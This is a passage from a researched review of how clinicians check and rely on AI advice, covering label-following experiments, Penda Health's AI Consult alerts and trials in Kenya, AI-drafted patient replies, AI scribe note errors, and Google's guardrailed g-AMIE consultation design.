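By following the label, the physicians made the mistake harder to discover. When the drug worked, they gave it to about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, so they saw what happened without it in only about three. This removed most of the evidence that could have contradicted the label. In a hospital, too, if doctors always treat the patients whom the software flags, they never learn how those patients would have done untreated.

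Lack of evidence does not fully explain the physicians' ratings. In the experiment with the useless drug, the average physician treated about 11 "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated, and about 70% of each group recovered. That should have been enough to suggest that the drug did little, but physicians still rated it at 47.2.

Neither experiment had a group without labels, so the overall belief in a useless drug can't be attributed to the AI. People often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway. The labels account for the difference of about 20 points between the two groups of patients. Even that effect may not be specific to AI, because Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 among internet volunteers, in a version of the task that did not explicitly attribute the labels to an AI. In the new experiment where they measured attitudes, how reliable physicians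 thought the AI was had no detectable effect on how often they gave the drug. Both results fit Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument that people follow wrong information from many sources.

Vinas and colleagues also accept that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the invented illness, and nobody had told them that the AI was experimental. Doctors normally work with classifications that others have tested, and they can't retest each one on their own patients. These are better reasons for trusting the labels at first than for the final ratings, which came after 60 outcomes. Real outcomes are slower, rarer and harder to interpret than a message on the screen, so clinicians would probably find it even harder to learn from them.

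### Confidence after a wrong answer

In *Success and failure of human-AI collaboration in clinical reasoning* (Ong, Seo and colleagues, 2026), feeling unsure, which might prompt a doctor to recheck bad advice, was a poor guide. Ten ophthalmologists, ten trainees and ten senior medical students worked on 30 difficult published eye cases, alone and in conversation with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their average accuracy rose from 45% alone to 60% with the model, which scored 70% by itself, but one participant in five did worse with it.

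Participants became more confident and reported less mental effort whether the collaboration succeeded or failed. Greengrass adds that confidence rose even when a right answer became wrong, and that it rose without justification in about a third of cases. In 58.6% of failures, the person accepted a wrong idea from the model.

Part of the added confidence could come from thinking about a case twice. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that trainee radiologists changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings after seeing the AI's output, mostly upwards, but changed their classification in only 9.7%. The study had no group that reread the images without AI, so it could not separate the AI's effect from a second look's. Whatever the cause, relying on doctors to check when they feel unsure would fail in many of the cases where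 the AI has misled them.

The model also helped least on the hardest cases. Ong and colleagues found a significant gain on cases that more than 47% of participants had solved alone, and no detectable gain on those that fewer than 30% had solved.

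## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: background checks with three levels of alert

Penda Health, a chain of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has used an LLM with real patients since February 2024. Its software, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes and points out possible mistakes. The more common problem there has been clinicians not acting on sound advice, whereas most of the measured harm in the experiments with written cases came from doctors following an AI when it was wrong.

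Penda's clinics are open day and night and see over 1,000 patients a day. Most of their clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe without a doctor after three years of training and a year's internship. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

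### The on-request version

In the first version, a clinician pressed a button in the patient's record and chose a type of feedback, such as a short summary or a detailed review. The software sent the visit's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displayed the reply. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months of 2024, so the 60% may come from a later month.

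Clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that they often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. This limits how much on-request advice can help, because a clinician who is confident but wrong sees no reason to ask for it. When Penda's clinicians did ask, they chose the short summary (61% of requests) more often than the detailed review (15%). They complained that the software sometimes suggested drugs they could not get in Kenya, and that it had mistaken a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

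Penda's staff reviewed 100 of the model's replies to clinicians who had asked for advice. They found none harmful, but in many cases the clinician had ignored correct advice they could have acted on.

### How the background check works

In January 2025, Penda introduced a version of AI Consult that runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and clicks elsewhere. The software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, along with instructions that include a summary of clinical guidelines, details of Penda's clinics and examples of problems at each level of severity. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

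Green means no concerns, and a tick appears. Yellow means a moderate concern, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient, and a pop-up blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. They can then leave the entry as it is. If they change it, the software checks it again and may return a different colour.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis did not account for the blood result, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but a yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and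 a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Reading yellow alerts is optional, so another clinician might not have read this one.

Because clinicians write an entry before the software comments on it, they form their own view first, as in a cognitive forcing design. But that view becomes part of the model's input, and Lopez and colleagues found that a doctor's wrong list can mislead GPT-4o, the model Penda uses. The input is also limited to what the clinician has typed. If the clinician never listened to the patient's chest, the model may flag the missing examination but cannot supply the finding.

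### What testing changed

Penda first tried running the check only when a patient moved to another part of the clinic, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. Checking much earlier would have produced comments on unfinished notes. Running the check when the clinician leaves a field avoids both problems, but only if the clinician writes during the visit. Some clinicians were used to completing the record after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda had to coach them to complete it during the visit.

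The new trigger also caused a fault. A red pop-up about one field could appear while the clinician was already typing in the next. When they clicked to acknowledge it, the software treated the click as leaving the new field, checked the half-written note and often produced another red pop-up. The engineers fixed this by stopping clicks that acknowledge an alert from triggering a check.

Penda adjusted the thresholds by rewriting the model's instructions and examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, continued to trigger red alerts because clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Early versions also produced red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues considered these alerts reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to record histories very differently. Penda therefore relaxed the threshold, accepting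 some incomplete histories to reduce the risk that clinicians would start ignoring red alerts. According to OpenAI, the software also flagged missing blood pressure readings in children, which Penda does not routinely take.

The original design had only the red pop-up. Penda added the yellow bell for problems worth mentioning that did not justify an interruption. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing after a check would wait in case an alert was still coming.

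Slow replies caused similar delays. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work during the first weeks and found that replies took far too long because so many checks were running at once. The engineers rewrote the code and brought the average reply time below three seconds. Penda also chose a fast model over slower reasoning models, even though these might handle difficult cases better, because advice is much less useful after the clinician has moved on.

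The tick may reassure clinicians more than it should. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of visits found errors in 20.5% of diagnoses and 33.6% of treatments whose final colour was green. A clinician who takes the tick as approval would leave these errors in place. Penda could test this by hiding the tick from some clinicians and comparing how many errors remain in their green visits with how many remain when clinicians see it.

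### Shadow mode and the "left in red" rate

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in shadow mode, checking their notes and recording the colours but showing them nothing. Penda could then compare how often clinicians fixed a problem after seeing an alert with how often they fixed one unprompted.

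Its main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the final check of at least one category was red. At first, showing the alerts made almost no difference, and the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda reviewed the red alerts and judged most of them good, so it looked into why clinicians were not acting on them.

A clinician who did not act on an alert might not have seen it, might have dismissed it unread, or might have read it and disagreed. In the first weeks, a technical problem meant that red alerts did not always appear. OpenAI says clinicians often ignored the ones they did see because they did not realise how important the alerts were. During this period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult generated several red alerts that recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. The software did not yet record acknowledgements,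 so it is unclear whether the clinician saw these alerts.

In March, Penda began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and training sessions covered real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved care. Penda also told each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their peers, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those in shadow mode. Penda had also just made the alerts faster and more reliable, which may explain part of the drop. Not everyone improved, and the clinicians who left the most visits in red got worse towards the end.

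The left-in-red rate measures whether clinicians cleared the model's red alerts, which doesn't always help the patient. One clinician complained about red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep any medicine down. Leaving that alert in red was probably right, but it would have worsened the clinician's ranking. Peer comparison could therefore push clinicians to follow wrong alerts as well as correct ones.

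### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They found clinically meaningful errors less often when the clinician had AI Consult, by the amounts shown in the table.

| Type of error | Reduction before coaching | Reduction once coaching began (95% confidence interval) |
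|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

Before coaching, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. After coaching began, AI Consult prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14 and a diagnostic error in about one in 18. Judging by those figures, the reviewing physicians found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and diagnostic errors in roughly 35%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that such high error rates, and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors, may have inflated the benefit. The reviewers also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

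Another difficulty is that the reviewers judged written notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end, notes by clinicians with the tool had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A clinician who asked the same questions as before but recorded more of the answers would appear to have made fewer errors. This probably explains some of the improvement in history-taking, but it is less likely to explain why clinicians with the tool also prescribed the wrong medicine less often.

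Clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any category was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the colours, but stayed between 45% and 50% in shadow mode. The Indian doctors who saw highlighted drug interactions also began to prescribe fewer dangerous combinations in the first place. This is encouraging after the Polish colonoscopy study, but Penda did not test how its clinicians performed once the tool was off. The clinicians may also have partly learned to write notes that the model was less likely to flag.

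The additional checking lengthened the median visit from 13.0 minutes without AI Consult to 16.4 minutes with it. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who reviewed the notes. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda.

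### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients benefited. The Gates Foundation paid for this trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Staff phoned the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing whose clinicians had the tool, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians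 decided which cases counted as failures.

Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the difference, probably because the split between the two groups varied widely by clinic. One clinic had 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without, and another had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics with a larger share of AI Consult patients, the unadjusted figures would make the tool look worse than it was. Either difference could be due to chance.

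The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, an ambitious target for primary care. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients have conditions that get better by themselves. Better decisions may therefore change few outcomes. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

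The family physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). But the trial found no clear improvement in several practices, including the use of antibiotics for fever, malaria prescriptions and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons covered few patients, so they could have missed an effect. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, which suggests that the tool doesn't have to add three minutes to every visit.

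The trial may also have underestimated AI Consult's effect. It began in the same network of clinics four days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the tool before and learned from it. Agweyu and colleagues add that clinicians in the two groups worked side by side and could have discussed what the tool had taught them.

### Did clinicians ignore good advice?

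The trial's family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% and mostly so in another 42.4%. They rated the advice neutral in 4.0% and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

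These totals imply that, for red alerts, under-reliance was at least ten times as common as over-reliance. Clinicians can't have followed bad advice more than 42 times, because only 42 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate. Even if all 195 responses that followed the advice fully were unjustified, along with every response to the 82 alerts that were neutral or worse, they would account for at most 277 of the 716 unjustified responses. In the other 439 or more, the clinician failed to follow safe advice fully, without what the physicians considered a good reason.

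Some of this under-reliance may have been harmless. Advice can be safe and appropriate without being necessary, and a clinician who followed the important part and skipped the rest would count as partly following it. In the 2025 study, the reviewing physicians found an error in only 46% of the diagnoses and 68% of the treatments left in red. The clinician may also have known something that was not in the notes, such as that the patient could not afford a test. But over-reliance could be the larger problem only if the physicians' reviews were badly wrong in hundreds of cases.

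The count of red alerts cannot show how well clinicians recognise bad advice, because the model gave so little of it. A review of the on-request version, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), provides more evidence. Physicians examined 1,469 visits from 2024 and found that the model had given potentially harmful advice in 115 of them. Clinicians appeared to adopt this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. In 362 visits, they continued with a potentially harmful plan although the model had offered helpful guidance. Failing to use helpful guidance was again much more common than adopting harmful advice, by about five to one.

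The rates are more worrying than the counts, because the researchers calculated that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. If this meant clinicians were drawn to bad advice, persuading them to follow more alerts could be dangerous.

A more likely explanation is that clinicians tend to leave their notes as they are. They made no changes in response to the model in 62% of visits. The researchers re-examined the cases they had classed as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen. Clinicians who changed nothing would seem to have adopted the model's advice in such cases, but to have ignored it when the advice was good. The same habit could therefore produce both the high adoption rate and the low one. It does not explain every case, since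 at least one clinician prescribed an unsuitable antibiotic on the model's advice.

Under-reliance was therefore the main failure in these clinics, but clinicians were not reliably separating good advice from bad. If they had followed every red alert in the trial's sample, they would have acted on about 22 safe alerts for each unsafe one. That would probably have been better than what they did, but following an unsafe alert can do serious harm, so encouraging clinicians to follow alerts more often is not enough. Penda could also ask clinicians why they left an alert in red, with one-click options such as "patient declined", "already done" and "I disagree". Reviewers could then check a sample of the disagreements, correct the model's instructions where the clinician was right, and leave those visits out of the clinician's ranking.

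## Drafted replies and notes: reviewing text that reads well

AI Consult comments on what a clinician has already written. With drafted replies and visit notes, the AI writes first and the clinician has to find any errors in the draft.

Many patients can write to their clinic through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical record. When a message arrives, the software passes it, often with a summary of the record, to a language model, which drafts a reply. At NYU Langone Health in New York, clinicians who open a message can start with the draft, write a reply from scratch or use the ordinary reply screen, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use AI in clinicians' inboxes.

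A draft is harder to check than an alert because an alert usually makes one claim, while a reply may make ten, and nothing on the screen marks the one that is wrong. Clinicians have to open the record to confirm what a draft says, as with the reply about a cough, but reading the draft can feel like checking it. Good writing is also a poor guide to accuracy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which health professionals rated an AI's replies as more readable and empathetic than doctors' replies, with no significant difference in accuracy.

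### A simulated inbox with four planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages each, with AI-generated replies to review and edit. Four of the replies contained significant errors, including a misspelled medicine name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.

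The fourth reply answered a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. The draft offered general advice about stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 physicians noticed the problem.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the four errors in AI-drafted replies. At least 13 physicians missed each error. One physician corrected all four, and the rest each sent at least one reply containing an error. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

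For each of these faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error but at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four must have edited it and still left the error in.

Afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them, 80% said the drafts reduced their cognitive workload and 75% considered them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, as one would expect from the complacency experiments.

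The simulation had no group that answered the same messages without drafts. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway, so the results can't show how many misses the draft caused. The outdated vaccine advice is easier to attribute to the draft, because a physician who knew the current guidance would have had no reason to write the old version. The patients were also fictitious, and a doctor may read more carefully when a real child could be harmed.

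### Drafts in real inboxes

In real use, clinicians ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed about ten months of audit logs of software use by 75 professionals at the New York health system. They chose to start with the draft 19.4% of the time. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system improved its instructions to the model. Physicians preferred short drafts, and support staff preferred warmer ones.

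The software drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of the messages received no reply. Clinicians may still have read some of the drafts for those messages.

Clinicians took a median of 331 seconds to respond when they used a draft, 24 seconds less than the 355 seconds they took when they wrote from scratch. If a clinician uses one draft in five and spends more than six seconds looking at each of the other four, the drafts take more time than they save. Clinicians also chose which drafts to use, and may have chosen them for the easier messages.

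Other health systems have had similar results. At Stanford, clinicians used an average of 20% of drafts and spent no less time on messages, according to HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* (2024). *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reports that 122 physicians in San Diego with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and about the same time replying, though their replies were longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it.

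This seems to contradict the simulation, in which many physicians sent faulty drafts untouched. One difference is that physicians in the simulation were asked to review every draft, while clinicians with a real inbox can discard the ones they dislike. Discarding drafts offers limited protection because clinicians probably keep the ones that seem most plausible, and the reply about stomach viruses was plausible. These usage figures don't show how many errors reached patients.

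### What a draft leaves out

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much clinicians at a rural health system linked to Dartmouth College would need to edit AI-drafted replies to patients. The health system was not using AI drafts for live messages, so the researchers could not watch clinicians edit them. Instead, they collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians and used most of them to train models. They then compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies on test sets of 100 to 300 messages. A separate model matched each draft with the clinician's reply and estimated how much the clinician would have to add and delete to turn one into the other.

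The best models would have reduced editing by 25% to 26%, but using a colleague's reply as the draft would have reduced it by only 24%. Much of the estimated editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians, who can write different acceptable replies to the same message. In practice, a clinician would probably accept many sentences they would not have written themselves, which saves time but also means the draft influences what the reply covers.

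The models tended to give an answer where clinicians asked a question. The table shows how often replies contained each kind of content. The model figures are averages for three small models without special training or instructions.

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
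| Medical plan, such as a test | 19% | 82% |

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI's reply suggested that the drug might require some adjustment in her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who only checked each sentence for accuracy could have sent the AI's reply, because a reply can be a poor answer even if every sentence in it is true.

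Training the small models on examples built around these kinds of content raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29%. Such training may help more than asking clinicians to read more carefully, because it puts the missing question on the screen. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guesses that a draft would offer a substantial benefit only if clinicians needed to edit less than 30% of it.

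In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly, or telling the AI what to change. Telling the AI what to change took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors. A clinician who asks for a change also has to check the new version, because the model may alter more than the clinician intended.

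### Errors in AI-written visit notes

An AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient, transcribes it and drafts the visit note, which the clinician edits and signs. Unlike someone answering a portal message, the clinician was at the visit and can check the draft against memory. This check becomes less reliable as the day goes on and the clinician sees other patients.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They found accidental omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 5.3% of the drafts, an error posed a risk of serious harm if nobody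 corrected it. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed, and another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes.

Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes unedited. If the unedited notes contained serious errors as often as the assessed drafts did, physicians would have signed about 60 of the 7,545 notes with a serious error and no edits. The true number could be lower, because physicians may have left notes alone when they were correct. It could also be higher, because physicians assessed drafts from their own visits and may have missed errors.

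*One note in three* (2026) used AI to check 565 notes from three commercial scribes for errors against transcripts of 142 consultations. About a third of the notes contained a verified error. Similarly, 32% of the UC Davis notes had at least one error that the physicians rated as posing some risk, although the two studies counted errors differently. The Veterans Health Administration compared notes from 11 AI scribes with notes that 18 clinicians wrote from the same recorded visits. *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes* reports that the AI notes were consistently of lower quality.

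Clinicians do correct many substantive errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edits in 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Forty percent of the edits involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% involved symptoms and 27.3% involved medicines. One draft recorded a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg.

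In interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 30 clinicians described errors that a later reader of the note would have little reason to suspect. A draft could attribute a spouse's organ transplant to the patient, present a possible diagnosis as certain, or leave out symptoms the patient had denied having, which other doctors need to follow the reasoning.

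*For the record*, a review of this technology, cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. So checking can work well, at least for errors that look wrong on the page. According to the review, omissions may be harder to find because the clinician has to notice what is missing. It also cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, a long time in a busy clinic.

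### Does editing decline with use?

If clinicians become complacent about an AI scribe, they should edit its text less over time. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, followed 1,868 physicians at a US health network that introduced the AI scribe Abridge. They estimate that the share of AI text physicians accepted unedited was 4.0 percentage points higher after two to five months of access than in the first month, and 10.8 points higher after six to twelve months.

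The paper's other figures cast doubt on whether this rise shows growing complacency. The average acceptance rate was between 80% and 90% throughout. Among primary care physicians, it was already 80% to 85% soon after they gained access, so their estimated rise of 30.5 points would take them above 100%. The estimates may count months in which a physician did not use the scribe as zero acceptance. If so, the rise mostly reflects physicians starting to use the scribe and is weak evidence of how carefully they edited.

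Even a real decline in editing would have several possible explanations. Aslim and colleagues suggest that physicians learn to work with the scribe, for example by giving it more information during the visit, and that the types of visit or physician may have changed. The software may also have improved. Aslim and colleagues did not measure errors in the signed notes, so their study can't show whether physicians had less to correct or had stopped checking.

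Physicians differ widely in how much they edit. At UC Davis, the average share of words changed per physician ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Taylor and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor how many notes are heavily edited and how many are not edited at all, as an early sign of changing vigilance. This takes little work because the software already records edits, but physicians in Biro's study edited a draft and still missed its one dangerous error. To find such errors, a hospital would also need to compare some signed notes with the recordings. At the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, the recordings are available for only 30 days.

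### Links from the text to its source

Linking each sentence to its source makes checking easier. In Abridge, a clinician can highlight any part of a note and see the transcript passage that supports it, instead of searching a 20-minute conversation for one remark about a dose.

Hospitals already use such links, but the published tests have mostly measured convenience. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* reports that clinicians found links in record summaries intuitive and easy to use, and calls for further validation. In a pilot described in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians often reviewed heart failure patients' records faster with linked summaries, without losing accuracy. Neither result shows that clinicians will open the link beside a sentence that is wrong. The finding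 that doctors accepted wrong advice far more often when it came with a citation suggests that a link may sometimes reassure people who never follow it.

Links also don't help clinicians catch omissions or transcription errors. A symptom left out of the note has no sentence to click on. The transcript is itself an AI output, and in Abridge's own tests its speech recognition gets 12.7% of words wrong, although it captures 97.0% of medical terms. If it gets a dose wrong, the note will match the transcript and the link will appear to confirm the error.

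### Highlighting doubtful passages

Software can also direct the reader's attention by highlighting text that may be wrong. *CARE* (2026) tested a system that flags unsupported sentences in medical summaries and important source sentences that the summaries leave out. Unlike links, these flags can reveal omissions. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, reviewed summaries with and without the flags. They identified 50.4% of the omissions without flags and 79.0% with them, but the second figure counts every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it. With the flags, clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the invented sentences and left the rest unchanged.

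Highlighting may also make people less careful with the rest of the text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring a model's uncertainty about each passage, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted parts. Such methods work worst when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because its uncertainty then appears low. The mammogram readers who overlooked unmarked cancers behaved much as *SpanUQ* would predict. To test whether the same happens with text, a trial would have to compare the number of errors reviewers miss in unhighlighted passages with the number missed by reviewers who see no highlighting.

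### Seeded errors and fewer drafts

Biro and colleagues planted errors to measure how well physicians check. A hospital could also plant them routinely to keep clinicians alert. If a clinician pressed "send" on a draft with a planted error, the software would stop the message, point out the error and record the miss. Getting this feedback and seeing errors more often should help clinicians catch real ones. But a software fault could send a planted error to a patient, and frequent tests could make clinicians reject good drafts. There appears to be no trial of routinely planting errors in message drafts or visit notes.

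Producing fewer drafts is also untested. The New York researchers propose generating them only for messages where a draft is likely to help, which could remove many unused drafts. The software could instead wait until the clinician asked for a draft. This carries less risk than Penda's on-request advice did, because a clinician who doesn't ask for a draft writes the reply themselves, as they did before AI. Requiring a click would also give clinicians a moment to consider the message before seeing the AI's answer.

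Seegmiller and colleagues propose replacing the draft with a hint about what the reply might cover, such as a question about symptoms. For the woman with nausea, the hint might be to ask about other causes, leaving the physician to think of pregnancy. Writing the reply would give up most of the time saving, but the physician would not have to find the flaw in a finished draft. Nobody appears to have compared such hints with full drafts in a live inbox.

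## A review screen for consultations conducted by AI

Some newer AI systems interview the patient themselves, so a physician has to check a consultation they did not attend, whereas a clinician who corrects an AI scribe's note was present at the visit. The physician also has more to check: a conversation, a note, a list of possible diagnoses, a plan and a message to the patient. Progressive disclosure is one way to fit all this on a screen.

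### Where progressive disclosure comes from

The principle of progressive disclosure comes from ordinary software design. *Progressive Disclosure*, by the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, defines it as showing only the most important options at first and keeping specialised ones on a second screen until the user asks for them. A phone's camera, for example, opens with the shutter and the zoom. Nielsen writes that four decades of evidence support the pattern. Beginners learn faster and make fewer mistakes, and experts need only one extra click.

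The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Provide guidance & instill confidence with non-obtrusive feedback loops* applies the idea to clinical software and calls it "gradual disclosure". It tells designers to show the information essential to the task first, mark clearly that more is available, and let clinicians open further detail and control how much they see.

All of this relies on users knowing when they need more. Someone who wants a camera setting will look for it, but a clinician who believes a wrong summary has no such reason to open the evidence against it. Penda's clinicians, for example, often skipped on-request advice when a case looked familiar. Muralidhar (2025), in *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*, showed layered prototypes of an AI diagnosis tool to eight doctors and eight medical students, among others.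 Their feedback supported giving explanations gradually and in small pieces, but opinions about a prototype cannot show whether layering helps anyone find an error.

### How g-AMIE divides the consultation

AMIE (the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for medical consultations by text chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a restricted version called g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"). It takes the patient's history but is not allowed to give individual medical advice, meaning any diagnosis or patient-specific recommendation. A physician reviews the case and then gives the advice.

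The chat has three phases. In the first, g-AMIE asks about the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history. In the second, it drafts a list of possible diagnoses, which the patient does not see, and asks questions that could distinguish between them. In the third, it summarises the patient's answers, invites corrections and explains that a physician will review the conversation. A separate AI component checks each of g-AMIE's replies and rewrites any that contain advice specific to the patient.

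In one simulated chat, an actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. When g-AMIE summarised her history and asked whether it had missed anything, she added that her vomit had twice looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding in the gut. She then asked whether she might have cancer. g-AMIE replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities and that she would receive instructions by email after a doctor had assessed her case.

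After the chat, the software writes a SOAP note, a standard four-part medical note. "Subjective" covers what the patient reports, "objective" covers measurements and test results, "assessment" gives the possible diagnoses with reasons, and "plan" lists the next steps. The software writes the first two parts from the transcript and uses them to write the other two. It then drafts a message that explains the diagnoses and plan to the patient in plain language.

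### The clinician cockpit

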